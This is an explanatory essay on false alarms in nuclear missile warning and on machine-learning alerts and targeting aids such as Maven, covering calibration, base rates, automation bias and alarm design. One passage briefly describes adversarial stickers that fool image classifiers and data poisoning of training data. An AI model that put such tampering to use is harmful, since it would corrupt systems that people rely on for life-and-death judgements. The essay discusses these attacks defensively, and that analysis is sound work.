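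The Office of the Historian's *National Security Policy* quotes Carter's handwritten reply that the mistake "should have been reported to me immediately". Brzezinski's deputy, David Aaron, complained that he could not tell from Brown's memorandum what had happened.

Brown also told Carter that a new rule had made a recurrence impossible, because nobody could connect the test computer to the main system without warning everyone concerned. Four months later, test data passed as real on two consecutive days. According to the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *NORAD False Events* (1980), a computer at a new radar site processed a simulated target as real on 5 March, and an operator in Australia put a switch in the wrong position on 6 March. Everyone involved in the second test had received 72 hours' notice. The precautions had not prevented new mistakes but had limited their effects, as the officers quickly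 recognised both errors and no forces reacted.

### The faulty chip, June 1980

NORAD continuously sent test messages to the other command posts to check the lines. These had the same format as an attack warning, with zeros in place of the missile counts. In 1980 a 46-cent chip began replacing some of the zeros with 2s. On 28 May this produced false counts for about six seconds, and nobody acted on them. The next alarm, in the early hours of 3 June, lasted much longer. The times below come from the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), another memorandum from Brown to Carter.

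| Time after first false display | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 minutes | SAC's display shows 2 missiles, and soon 200 |
| Under 2 minutes | SAC orders bomber crews to their aircraft to start engines |
| 6 minutes | SAC's display shows 2,020 missiles, apparently detected by radar |
| 12 minutes | Pentagon display shows 200 missiles, then 220 that have already landed |
| 32 minutes | Threat assessment conference ends |
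| 33 minutes | SAC ends its alert |

NORAD's display showed nothing because it received its data by another route. When SAC telephoned, NORAD's officers said they had no sign of a launch. Officers at the different posts had reason to distrust the warning because the sensors had detected no missiles, the numbers did not follow the sequence of a real attack, and each post saw different numbers. People in the Pentagon must also have doubted the claim that 220 missiles had already landed.

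Brown wrote that the command posts had recognised the error within two or three minutes but took another half hour to stand down. Hart and Goldwater found that the Pentagon's duty officer had called the threat assessment conference partly to end the incident by making sure everybody knew there was no attack. But Pacific Command had a standing procedure to prepare its airborne command post whenever such a conference began. The aircraft took off after NORAD's commander had confirmed there was no threat.

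NORAD then ran its computers in the same configuration to reproduce the fault, and succeeded on 6 June. A software change that should have caught the error did not. SAC's display showed 2,000 missiles, and crews started their engines again, three days after the same fault had caused a false alarm. SAC ended this alert after 17 minutes.

NORAD later removed the missile count from the line-check message and installed a display of what it was sending to the other posts. Until then, its officers could not see the false warnings they were transmitting. SAC told its duty officers that, under most conditions, they should compare NORAD's warning with direct sensor data before alerting crews.

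A story usually told about November 1979 may actually describe the alarm of 3 June 1980. Robert Gates, a former member of the White House staff, wrote in his memoirs that Odom woke Brzezinski at 3 a.m. to report 250 Soviet missiles, and then 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute from telephoning Carter when Odom called again to say that other systems showed no launches. The National Security Archive dated the call to 9 November 1979. But the June alarm began at 2:26 a.m., and the faulty chip was filling displays with 2s, which would fit the figure of 2,200. Odom also wrote that he had monitored that night's conference.

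### Stanislav Petrov and the Soviet satellite alarm, 1983

In September 1983 Stanislav Petrov was on duty at Serpukhov-15, a satellite monitoring station outside Moscow. According to WGBH's *The unsung Soviet officer who averted nuclear war* (2017), a Soviet fighter had recently shot down a Korean airliner, and hardliners in the Kremlin increasingly believed that an American attack was imminent.

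Shortly after midnight, a siren sounded and a wall panel lit up with the word "LAUNCH" in red letters, according to the History channel, which drew on David Hoffman's book *The Dead Hand*. The system rated the warning as highly reliable. It then reported more missiles, five in all, and a second warning read "MISSILE ATTACK".

Petrov told his commanders that the alarm was false. According to Russia Matters' *In the Thick of It*, he reasoned that a real attack would involve far more than five missiles, and ground radars had found no evidence of one. Investigators took six months to trace the error to a satellite that had registered sunlight reflected off cloud tops as missile launches. Programmers then rewrote the software to filter out such reflections.

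The incident stayed secret until the early 1990s, and much of what people know about Petrov's reasoning comes from interviews he gave decades later. In a 2015 interview with TIME, which the AI Incident Database reproduces, he remembered the satellites reporting the missiles "with the highest degree of certainty". He said he had put the chance that the warnings were real at 50-50, and that he did not want to be responsible for starting a third world war. Only his own account supports the 50-50 estimate, and he may have remembered his doubts as clearer than they were.

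A high reliability rating is calibrated if warnings with that rating prove true as often as it implies. The Soviet designers could not have checked this against real attacks, because there had been none. If the rating measured how closely the satellite data matched the expected appearance of a launch, a reflection that looked like a launch would also have received a high rating. Displaying the rating would then have made the warning look better supported without adding evidence from another source.

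The number of missiles was more useful. If the warning alone left even odds of an attack, and if one real attack in 100 would begin with as few as five missiles while half of all false alarms would show that few, the low count has a likelihood ratio of 1/50. The probability of an attack then falls to about 2%. This result depends heavily on Petrov's assumption that an American attack would begin with many missiles. If the United States had planned to begin with a few missiles aimed at Soviet leaders, the same count would have been much weaker evidence of a false alarm.

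The radars could detect missiles only once they rose above the horizon, so in the first minutes after a reported launch they would have detected nothing, whether or not the launch was real.

Petrov's remark about starting a war explains why he could reject the warning even if he thought it was as likely to be real as false. Confirming a false alarm might have led to a nuclear war that would not otherwise have happened. Rejecting a real warning could have kept the Soviet Union from retaliating before the missiles landed, but the attack would already have been under way. If he thought confirming a false alarm was the worse mistake, he would have needed better than even odds that the attack was real before confirming it.

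### The Hawaii alert, 2018

On 13 January 2018, Hawaii's emergency management agency sent the public a message that a ballistic missile was on its way, ending with "THIS IS NOT A DRILL". No sensor had detected a missile. According to a preliminary investigation by the US Federal Communications Commission (MPR News, 2018), a supervisor had started an unannounced drill during a shift change by telephoning the day-shift warning officers. The drill wrongly included the words "This is not a drill", and one officer believed it.

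The FCC concluded that the officer had failed to hear or understand the instructions identifying the exercise as a test. It also blamed the agency's procedures, which let one person send a missile alert without a second warning officer's confirmation (Honolulu Star-Advertiser, *FCC's final report on false missile alert cites human error and poor safeguards*, 2018). A second officer who heard the same telephone call might have made the same mistake. Calling the military command responsible for detecting missiles would have been a better check.

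The FCC's *Report and Recommendations on Hawaii Emergency Management Agency* (2018) found that the agency took 13 minutes to announce on social media that its missile alert was false, and 38 minutes to send a correction through the official alert systems. In *Hawaii False Missile Alert*, McGinnis (2018) told the Senate that the delay had made a widespread panic worse. People who relied on the official alerts would have waited longer for the correction than an intercontinental missile takes to arrive.

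### Did the safeguards work?

Officials who reviewed the American alarms mostly thought they had posed little danger of nuclear war. Hart and Goldwater rejected the suggestion that the United States had come close to nuclear war in June 1980, because people had correctly judged the false data and prevented any irrevocable reaction. In talking points about the alarms, Brown wrote that there was "no chance" of irretrievable action based on ambiguous computer information. In an earlier memorandum to Carter, he had been less confident about the computers and called the situation "very serious".

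A run of good outcomes is weaker evidence of safety than Brown's "no chance" suggests. If each possible threat had a 1% chance of ending in disaster, there would still be a 23% chance of getting through all 147 safely. Most of the 147 were probably easy to dismiss, so the four threat assessment conferences are a better test. Even if each conference had a one-in-four chance of ending badly, there would be a 32% chance that all four ended well. The real risk was surely much lower, but the evidence for that comes from the checks themselves rather than the number of successes.

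According to the National Security Archive, the political scientist Scott Sagan argued that officials might have reacted more strongly if relations with Moscow had been worse or a Soviet missile test had coincided with a false alarm. Such a coincidence was quite possible. On 15 March 1980, nine days after the mistake with the switch in Australia, Soviet forces launched four missiles during training. GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981) reports that one appeared to be heading towards the United States.

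A political crisis would make an attack more likely. It would also weaken the evidence that a warning is false, since the enemy might have jammed or destroyed a radar that detects nothing. In November 1979 officers could trust the sensors that detected nothing partly because they had no reason to suspect sabotage.

GAO wrote that the false messages had "nearly caused an international crisis", and an official said in GAO testimony from 1985 that US forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". The recorded American actions don't show that anyone was close to ordering a nuclear attack. But Soviet officers watching bombers start their engines would have seen a real change in American forces. When journalists asked whether this could set off a chain reaction, a defence official could only hope that Soviet safeguards were as good as American ones. Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader,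 had complained to Carter about the 1979 alarm, but Odom dismissed the complaint as propaganda in *Brezhnev Message on the NORAD Alert*.

The American cases support the officials' view that several people with access to independent sensors can reject a convincing false warning. Petrov's case supports the critics more, because the outcome seems to have depended heavily on one officer's judgement at a time of high tension. Hart and Goldwater also asked whether the command posts could have handled a real attack that began while they were still tracing false data, but the record contains no answer.

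### How confirmation can fail

Different kinds of sensor may send their data through the same computer. In 1980 SAC received satellite data directly, but data from the radars that would detect most intercontinental missiles reached it only through NORAD. On 3 June a faulty chip at NORAD put false submarine-launched missiles on SAC's display, then 2,020 missiles that those radars had supposedly detected. The same fault thus created the warning and seemed to confirm it with another kind of sensor. The error was easier to spot because the numbers were random. A fault that sent consistent numbers to every command post would have been more dangerous.

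Shared expectations can also make a check on a warning fail. In March 1980, officers quickly recognised test data because they all knew a test was under way. If the Soviet Union had launched a missile during that test, the same knowledge might have led them to dismiss the real warning.

There isn't always enough time to check a warning. On 3 October 1979, a radar on the Pacific coast misidentified a rocket body falling from orbit as a missile launched by a submarine off Oregon. The National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022) quotes Odom's account of wondering how to use "the remaining four or five minutes". The following month's alarm took nearly six minutes to resolve by Brown's account, with satellites and radars working normally. That would have been too slow for the attack Odom feared.

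Military planning can further shorten the time available to confirm a warning. Bruce Blair, a specialist in nuclear command, argued that safeguards weakened in the late 1970s, when American war plans began to include launching missiles while an attack was still in progress. A president who wants that option cannot wait for the first explosion to confirm the warning.

### Artificial intelligence in warning

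In November 2024 the American and Chinese presidents, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping, affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This would still allow AI in the earlier steps. Software could classify heat signatures, combine satellite and radar data, or draft the assessment that a duty officer reads to senior commanders. It could therefore determine most of what the person making the decision knew.

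Officers rejected the alarms of 1979 and 1980 by comparing a processed display with data from individual sensors. They could not do this if an AI system combined the sensor data into a single confidence figure and showed them only that figure. The figure would also be hard to calibrate, since developers have no real nuclear attacks to train or test the system on and would have to rely on missile tests and simulations. A system trained to recognise simulated attacks might well have classified the November 1979 test data as a real attack. The officers recognised the data as false because the satellites and radars had not produced it.

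## Alerts and recommendations from machine-learning systems

Engineers wrote the rules behind most of the alerts described so far, such as a limit on the pressure in a vessel or the speed and heading of a typical missile. In machine learning, they instead give software thousands of labelled examples, such as aerial photographs in which people have marked the missile launchers. The software adjusts its settings until its answers mostly match the labels. The resulting model can find objects that nobody could define with a simple rule, but engineers can't easily work out why it flagged a particular one.

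A model that searches images typically gives each object a score between 0 and 1 for every type it is trained to recognise. A threshold or ranking then determines which objects the operator sees. The operator may see a box around part of the image labelled "launcher, 0.8". Unlike a simpler alert that only draws attention to the spot, this one includes a diagnosis, so the operator has to accept or reject an answer before forming his own.

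In many models, the scores for the types they were trained to recognize must add up to one. A model trained only on tanks, trucks and launchers will divide its score among those three even when the object is a combine harvester. A ranking can mislead in a similar way, because a list of the 100 highest-scoring objects contains 100 objects whether the area holds 500 targets or none.

### What a score of 0.8 means

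A model's scores are calibrated if objects with a score of 0.8 turn out to be targets 80% of the time, and likewise for every other score. To check this, testers group objects with similar scores and compare each group's average score with the share that really are targets. The usual summary is the expected calibration error:

Calibration error = Σ (*n* / *N*) × |average score − share that are targets|

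The sum runs over the groups, *n* is the number of objects in a group, and *N* is the total number of objects. If 200 objects score about 0.8 and 120 are targets, the gap for that group is 0.2.

A model that is perfectly calibrated in testing can be badly calibrated in use if targets are rarer there. Suppose a model learned from images in which 10% of objects were targets, and its scores were perfectly calibrated on them. The odds of a target were 1 to 9 before scoring, and a score of 0.8 means odds of 4 to 1, so that score has a likelihood ratio of 36. A military unit then uses the model in a region where only one object in 1,000 is a target. Targets and harmless objects each get the same spread of scores as before, so the likelihood ratio is still 36. But the starting odds are now 1 to 999, so an object with a score of 0.8 has odds of 36 to 999 of being a target, or a probability of about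 3.5%. The screen still shows 0.8.

| Score on the screen | Probability where 1 object in 10 is a target | Probability where 1 object in 1,000 is a target |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 0.9% |
| 0.8 | 80% | 3.5% |
| 0.95 | 95% | 15% |
| 0.99 | 99% | 47% |
| 0.999 | 99.9% | 90% |

The change divides the odds for every score by the same factor, 111, so the objects stay in the same order. An analyst with time to examine only 50 of them should still start at the top of the list, even though the scores are now badly wrong as probabilities.

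Engineers can correct the scores by dividing the odds by 111, but only if they know both base rates. In a war, the base rate in the field is largely a guess. If it could be anything from one in 100 to one in 10,000, a score of 0.8 could mean a probability as high as 27% or as low as 0.4%. The base rate also changes as a campaign goes on. Suppose an air force searches 100,000 objects, including 100 targets, with a detector as good as the warship's in the earlier example. At first, 9% of its alerts are true. Once the air force has destroyed 90 of the targets, only about 1% of the alerts are true.

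The average calibration error can hide how wrong the alerts are. Suppose the model gives a score of 0.8 to 35% of targets and about 1% of other objects, and 0.07 to everything else. In the region where targets are rare, the average calibration error is only about 0.07, because nearly all objects score 0.07. For the objects that score 0.8, which are the ones people see, the error is about 0.77.

### Unfamiliar conditions and decoys

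Correcting for the base rate works only if the model still separates targets from other objects as well as it did in testing. New terrain, weather or cameras can change that. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a US advocacy group, says that a model trained on overhead images of Houston would not perform well on images of Russia or Germany. The group also reports that the image-recognition software in Maven, the Pentagon's main AI targeting programme, had learned mostly from American operations in the Middle East and Afghanistan. When Russia invaded Ukraine, the software was of little use for monitoring refugees there until developers added satellite images of Ukraine to its training data.

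Scores don't necessarily fall in unfamiliar conditions. A high score means an image resembles the targets in the training data, and a harmless object in a new landscape may resemble them too. The Soviet satellite system had a similar weakness in 1983, when it rated reflected sunlight as a highly reliable sign of a missile launch. More training data helps, but the researcher Arthur Holland Michel, cited in Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications*, holds that a battlefield will always vary more than the limited data used to build and check a system.

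An enemy can also cause errors deliberately. Researchers have used pieces of tape to make an image-recognition system mistake a stop sign for a speed-limit sign. Americans for Responsible Innovation warns of data poisoning, in which an enemy tampers with training data so that the model misclassifies certain objects.

Decoys are an older and simpler method. If an enemy builds nine convincing decoys for every real launcher, no more than one launcher alert in ten can be correct, however well the model rejects trucks and buildings. A second model trained on similar photographs would probably mistake the decoys for launchers too. A heat sensor might distinguish them, unless the enemy has put heaters inside the decoys.

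### Summaries written by language models

Large language models, the technology behind chatbots, can turn a collection of reports into a short written assessment. According to Newsmax's *AI at War* (2026), Maven's users can query it in ordinary language through Claude, a model made by Anthropic. The arrangement was due to end because the Pentagon objected to Anthropic's demand that nobody use Claude for fully automated strikes or for tracking US citizens.

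Suppose an analyst reports that a building is probably a barracks, an informant says a missile unit may have moved there, and a drone image shows what could be a launcher. A language model might summarise this as "A missile unit with a launcher is operating from the barracks." If each report has a 70% chance of being right, and the three are independent, the whole sentence has only a 34% chance of being right. The summary is easier to read than the reports, but it leaves out "probably", "may" and "could".

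A summary can also hide where the reports came from. If the analyst and the informant both relied on the same old database entry, their reports amount to one piece of evidence, but a summary that mentions "multiple sources" makes them look like more. A human staff officer can make the same mistakes. But according to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), AI errors are now often plausible but false outputs, which are harder to notice than obvious failures. The barracks example is invented, and published accounts of errors involving Maven mostly concern its data and how people used it.

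### What Maven shows its users

The Pentagon launched Project Maven in 2017 to help analysts search drone footage. It has since grown into the Maven Smart System, which was built by the software company Palantir, combines more than 150 data inputs and helps plan strikes. In Democracy Now!'s *The AI War on Iran*, the Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson described the display as "Google Earth for war". White dots on a map show details such as coordinates, what is at the location, and whether it is friendly or hostile. Newsmax describes a Pentagon demonstration in which Maven turned an observed threat into a targeting workflow, weighed the available forces and presented a commander with options.

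Maven can supply the alert, the diagnosis and a proposed action in one program. Like the "F-14" label aboard USS Vincennes, the label on a dot on Maven's display doesn't by itself show how good the evidence is. That evidence could be yesterday's images or a ten-year-old database entry.

Most public claims about Maven's performance concern speed. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin cite a study in which an Army unit of 20 people using Maven performed comparably to a targeting cell with more than 2,000 staff in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, said that planners took six months to prepare about 1,000 targets for that invasion, while one person prepared twice as many in two weeks for the war with Iran. Even working 12 hours a day without a break, that person would have had about five minutes per target, which leaves little time to check anything. Sankar was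 promoting his company's product, however, and other people may have reviewed the targets separately.

A correct detection can also contribute to a wrong decision. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) describes a 2019 US raid in Syria against Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State. Maven detected a nearby vehicle that American personnel had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack that killed two men and maimed a third. The survivor said they were farm workers on their way home, but the US military rejected his claim. If he was telling the truth, Maven's detection was still correct. A vehicle near a raid justifies a closer look, but it is weak evidence of an enemy.

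Less is public about how Israeli systems present targets. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin write that Israel has used two systems in Gaza, Gospel and Lavender, to generate targeting recommendations and search large databases of suspected combatants. They think early reports that Lavender's operators had only seconds to decide on a strike were probably wrong, and that the system's use reflected the confidence levels Israeli commanders were willing to accept. If so, commanders chose the threshold, and a lower one would have produced more targets and a larger share of mistakes. Neither account describes what operators saw on the screen.

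### Minab and the war with Iran

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, and American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Two American Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in the town of Minab, killing more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children. The school stood on land that was once part of a military compound.

American officials have said little publicly about how AI contributed. According to The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike*, Admiral Brad Cooper, head of US Central Command, said that AI helped his staff process large amounts of information quickly, but that people made the final decisions on what to attack and when. By September 2026 the Pentagon had not published its investigation and declined to comment on it. United Nations investigators found reasonable grounds to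 conclude that the strike was a war crime, and wrote that the United States had not done everything feasible to verify the target.

Most of the detail comes from unnamed officials quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). They said the main intelligence database still listed the site as an Iranian Revolutionary Guard facility. Satellite images had shown walls separating the school from the base by 2017, and play markings in 2018. One analyst noted changes in 2019, but in a system not connected to the main database. Staff entered the site into Maven with its old classification, and it became one of the recommended targets for the first day. Maven had cut much of the work of preparing target lists from hours to minutes.

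The officials also said that some staff relied too much on Maven's AI and expected it to flag out-of-date or inconsistent intelligence, though it isn't clear why they expected this. A Palantir spokesperson said the company was not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying deficiencies in it, and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. After the strike, Palantir added functions that re-examine the intelligence behind a target. A person familiar with the work said the functions have already caught some anomalies.

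These accounts suggest two ways in which Maven may have made the error harder to catch, though they don't show that AI made the decision to attack a school, and an old database entry could have misled planners who had no AI at all. A recommendation based on the old classification could easily have looked like confirmation, but it added no evidence that the classification was right. And if Maven had no function for flagging old data, the absence of a warning was no evidence either, because there would have been no warning whether the site was a school or a naval base. Any staff who were reassured by the lack of a warning made the kind of error of omission that Skitka's students made in the flight simulator.

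The planners' time pressure also differed from that of a ship's captain, who may have minutes to identify an approaching aircraft. A school is a fixed site, and fifty analysts working ten hours a day could have spent an hour on each of 1,000 targets in two days. According to the officials, the administration's demand for an overwhelming first assault had shortened the time for finalising targets. The Pentagon had also cut its teams for preventing civilian harm by about 90%, and nobody from those teams reviewed the Minab site. The officials could not say whether a review would have raised questions about it.

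O'Connor (2026) reports in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* that strikes had hit 13,000 targets after a month. Former officials told him that the AI systems had largely performed as programmed, but the people using them may have been unable to keep up.

### Experiments on military AI advice

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested how people respond to AI advice when identifying aircraft. About 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China, Russia and France, judged whether aircraft belonged to their own military or an enemy's. They had seven or ten seconds for each aircraft, and some identifying features were partly or fully hidden. After most answers, they received advice from an adviser described as either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and as either extensively tested or still in testing. They could then change their answers.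 The advice was right or wrong at random.

Participants changed their answers in 23% of the rounds with advice. Random advice would have disagreed with their first answer about half the time, so they may have switched in nearly half of those rounds. The estimated chance of switching after AI advice was 20% for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25% for those with a moderate amount, and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI. However, the estimate for those with the most knowledge and experience is based on few people, since only 25 participants answered both knowledge questions correctly. Describing the AI as extensively tested raised switching by less than two percentage points.

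It is hard to tell how much of this switching was due to automation bias. In the practice rounds, with no time limit and nothing hidden, participants identified only 53% of the aircraft correctly, barely better than chance. Participants who were guessing had good reason to accept advice, especially from an adviser described as well tested.

In May 2025, 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, did the same task. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the AI's advice, the estimated chance of following wrong advice was 8% for cadets and 18% for the comparison group.

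Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin suggest that military education may explain the difference between cadets and the public. Cadets were also better at the task, getting 77% of the practice rounds right compared with 52% for the public. The difference between the groups remained after adjusting for these scores, but five practice rounds are a crude measure of skill. The researchers surveyed the public in 2022, when fewer people had used AI tools, and fewer than half of the cadets they invited took part. The overall switching rates are also uncertain, because they are 14% for cadets and 23% for the public in the paper's tables but 6.5% and 11.6% in its text.

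The study's other main finding looks doubtful. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of the rounds they analysed, far more often than they accepted wrong advice. They write that they included only rounds in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer, and they count 1,592 such rounds for the public. But 702 people did five easier rounds each, with AI advice in four-ninths of them, so only about 1,560 rounds would have had any AI advice. The count therefore seems to include rounds in which the AI agreed with the participant. If so, many people counted as rejecting correct advice had already given the right answer.

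Both experiments varied who gave the advice and how well tested the adviser supposedly was, and measured switching and general trust in AI. Neither varied how conspicuous the advice was. Both also showed participants every aircraft, so they provide no evidence about what happens when software determines which objects people see. The West Point result is an encouraging sign that officers will reject bad advice when they can check it on the same screen, but at Minab the contrary evidence was in another database.

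### More accurate alerts and less time to check them

A more accurate model could solve many of the problems with false alarms. If it kept the warship detector's 99% hit rate but cut the false-alarm rate from 1% to 0.1%, half of its alerts would be true instead of 9%. It could also combine altitude, speed, transponder codes and timetables for hundreds of aircraft at once, which the crew of Vincennes could not do for a single aircraft. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which wants legal limits on AI weapons, accepts that Maven has improved accuracy and reduced analysts' errors, though the group gives no error rates. Field evidence is scarce. Shabibi's analysis of Maven's early use in Somalia found no evidence that it reduced civilian harm, but the number of American strikes that used its algorithms remains secret.

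Kahn (2025), in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, argues that the main danger is how people use AI, and that merely putting a person in front of a machine gives a false sense of security. She points out that Navy F/A-18 pilots keep their hands off the control stick during a catapult launch because the computer does the job more safely. In her view, militaries are well placed to manage the risks because they can test systems and train their users. Ideally, AI would handle technical details and give people more time for larger decisions, including whether an attack is lawful.

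Critics doubt people will get this extra time. Americans for Responsible Innovation argues that when operations move fast, supervisors end up approving the machine's choices instead of making their own. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official quoted by O'Connor, said that militaries use these systems mainly to generate as many valuable targets as possible, and that leaders have confused speed and scale with victory.

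Suppose a team has 100 hours a day to check targets. Without AI, it receives 100 candidates a day, of which 10% are wrong, and an hour's check catches nine out of ten mistakes. One wrong target gets through each day. With AI, only 5% of candidates are wrong, but there are 1,000 of them, so the team has six minutes for each. If a check that short catches half the mistakes, 25 wrong targets get through each day. The share of approved targets that are wrong rises from 1.1% to 2.6%, even though AI has halved the error rate among candidates. If the team had used AI to find 100 better candidates and still spent an hour on each, one wrong target would get through every two days on average.

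The numbers are invented, but they show how both sides could be right about the same system. The outcome depends on whether commanders use the time they save to check targets or to strike more of them. In Iran, they seem to have used it much more for striking. AI could also give people more time in some situations. Brookings cites the analyst Larry Lewis's suggestion that an uncrewed vehicle could move closer to a possible threat and wait for better information, because losing the vehicle would not kill anyone.

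### Certification and testing

Americans for Responsible Innovation wants Congress to require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous weapon attacks. Commanders could waive the rule when a mission required it, and defences that have to react faster would be exempt. The group cites research suggesting that people can hardly begin to understand a situation in less than about three seconds, and that extra time helps until about seven seconds. It calls five seconds a minimum that doesn't guarantee meaningful oversight. The rule would not have helped at Minab, where the people who approved the target had much longer than five seconds.

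Its second proposal is more relevant to decision-support tools. Before the Pentagon awards a contract, the developer would have to show that its system meets standards for privacy, robustness, oversight, verification and explainability. A document called a model card would describe the training data and its gaps, the conditions in which testers had validated the system, its known failures, and the uses it was unsuitable for. The card should also give the share of targets in the training data. Without that figure, a military unit can't work out what a score of 0.8 means in a place where targets are rarer than in that data.

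*Safe and Effective* (2025), from the Washington think tank CNAS, recommends that contracts identify which parts of a system use AI, so that users and testers know it is there. It also recommends that operators work with developers from an early stage, and that testers keep revising their measures because good technical scores may not mean good performance in operations. Sorkin and Woods found the same problem when they modelled a machine and its operator together.

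Testing for rare errors requires a lot of data. To be 95% confident that a model's false-alarm rate is below one in 10,000, testers need to run it on about 30,000 harmless objects without a single false alarm. Thousands of photographs of the same few villages would not be enough, because they repeat the same conditions. Brookings recommends adding red teams, groups who attack a system as an enemy would. A red team might find that a cheap decoy defeats a model that passed every ordinary test, a weakness testers could not have found by measuring false alarms on harmless objects.

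## Designs that separate alerting from diagnosis

Aboard USS Vincennes, the label "F-14" drew attention to a track, identified it and provided much of the justification for firing a missile. A designer can separate these functions into three steps. An alert first draws the operator's attention and shows only what triggered it, such as "closing at 380 knots, no IFF reply". The operator then uses a second display to work out what the aircraft is. Finally, someone with authority over the weapons decides whether to fire.

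If alerting, diagnosis and firing are separate steps, each can have its own threshold, low for the alert and much higher for firing a missile. One person at one console could handle both the alert and the diagnosis. But the separation fails if the alert already includes an identification, or if the display used for diagnosis only repeats the data that triggered the alert.

### What an alert should show before the operator looks up

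In a 1995 paper, Woods treated an alarm as an attempt to direct the attention of someone who is already busy. He saw a paradox in this, because an operator has to know that an alarm can wait to ignore it sensibly, but finding that out uses some of the attention the operator hoped to save.

Woods proposed that people should be able to judge an alert partly through hearing or peripheral vision, learning roughly what it is about and how much it matters without concentrating on it or stopping their current task. For an air-defence operator, that would mean learning what triggered the alert, how soon to respond and how likely it is to be true.

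Woods's examples include the Apollo 11 landing. During the descent, an alarm went off and the computer displayed the code 1202. An astronaut read it out, and the reaction at mission control was "What's a 1202?" The number identified the alarm but didn't show whether the crew had to abandon the landing. Flight controllers had written their own rules for such alarms. The landing could continue if an alarm appeared once, or kept appearing while everything else looked normal.

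American air traffic control displays meet part of Woods's standard. According to Ruskin and colleagues, the system used near airports plays a rapid tone for two aircraft in conflict, a warble for an aircraft that is too low, and a slower tone for an emergency transponder code. A controller can recognise the kind of problem without reading anything. But the conflict tone sounds the same whether the system rates a conflict as almost certain or only just likely enough to trigger the alert.

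### Alerts that show how likely they are

A likelihood alarm has several levels that show how probable an event is. Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz (1988) tested such alarms on people who did a tracking task while deciding whether sets of four numbers came from a "signal" or from noise. An automated monitor indicated how likely a signal was. Sorkin and colleagues concluded that likelihood alarms could improve how people divided their attention without necessarily adding to their load. But only four people took part, and the advantage over an ordinary alarm appeared only when the workload was high.

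Wiczorek and Manzey ran a larger experiment in 2014, with 60 people in a simulated chemical plant. Participants calculated orders for chemicals and decided whether to repair containers of the finished product. Half of them had a simple alarm that showed green or red. The other half had an alarm that divided the same alerts into red alarms and amber warnings, which read "molecular weight is possibly too high". Of the 16 red alarms in each session, 14 were true. Half of each group could also click a button to see raw data that showed whether an alert was correct.

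| | Simple alarm | Red alarm | Amber warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repaired, when no check was possible | about 70% | 99% | 31% |
| Repaired without checking, when a check was possible | 1% | 63% | 1% |
| Checked first | 92% | 37% | 92% |

The people with red and amber alerts made fewer wrong decisions than those with the simple alarm, but only when neither group could check the raw data. When both groups could check it, they did equally well on the containers, but the people with graded alerts completed more orders in the ordering task. The levels helped them decide which alerts to check, and they made the diagnosis from the raw data. This is good evidence for separating alerting from diagnosis, although a check that takes one click and always gives the right answer is much easier than identifying an aircraft.

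A later experiment in the same Berlin laboratory, in which nobody could check the alerts, was less favourable to graded alarms. It compared two of them with two simple alarms, one with a low threshold and one with a high threshold. The high-threshold alarm on its own missed more faults than the others. But 69% of its alerts were true, compared with 43% for the low-threshold alarm, and participants acted on nearly all of them, so they missed the fewest faults with it.

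Adding levels helped less. A three-level system was not significantly better than the low-threshold alarm. With a four-level system, 10 of 14 people ignored most of the weakest warnings, so the extra level made little difference to them. The three-level system's amber warning was also almost useless as evidence, because it was correct 29% of the time and 30% of all containers were faulty.

A designer might therefore do better to raise the buzzer's threshold than to add another colour. Weak evidence could still go on a silent list. Silencing weak alerts would be hard to accept in air defence, where an attacker may produce only weak evidence at first, but a weak alert doesn't help an operator who ignores it.

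How often an alarm at each level is correct also depends on the base rate of faults. If only one container in 1,000 had been faulty, the red alarms in the 2014 experiment would have been correct 1.6% of the time instead of 88%.

### Telling operators the predictive value

A system can display a number instead of grading its alerts, but the choice of number matters. In *Not all information is equal*, Du, Huang and Yang (2019) gave 60 students two tasks: controlling a joystick and finding a person in drone photographs. An automated detector gave a "Danger" alert when it found someone. Students could look at only one task at a time, so checking the photographs lowered their score on the joystick task.

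One group knew the detector's predictive values, meaning how often its alerts and its silences were correct. Another knew its hit rate and how often it correctly stayed silent when nobody was there. The third group knew only its overall accuracy. The table shows how often each group left the photographs alone when the detector was silent, and its average score per trial out of 15.

| What the students knew | Trusted silence, weaker detector | Trusted silence, better detector | Score, weaker detector | Score, better detector |
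|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictive values | 84% | 91% | 10.97 | 12.22 |
| Overall accuracy | 47% | 80% | 10.58 | 12.15 |
| Hit and correct-rejection rates | 38% | 60% | 9.93 | 11.38 |

The weaker detector's silence was correct 92% of the time, so most of the other groups' checking was unnecessary. The students could not have worked this out from the hit and correct-rejection rates without the base rate, which nobody gave them. Knowing the predictive values had no significant effect on how often students obeyed an alert or how well they found people. It helped mainly by letting them continue the joystick task.

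Du and colleagues describe the ideal strategy as checking silent cases at the rate at which silence is wrong, which would be 8% for the weaker detector. This is probability matching, which is usually no better a policy for silence than for alarms. The students' higher scores are better evidence that the information helped than the closeness of their checking rate to 8%.

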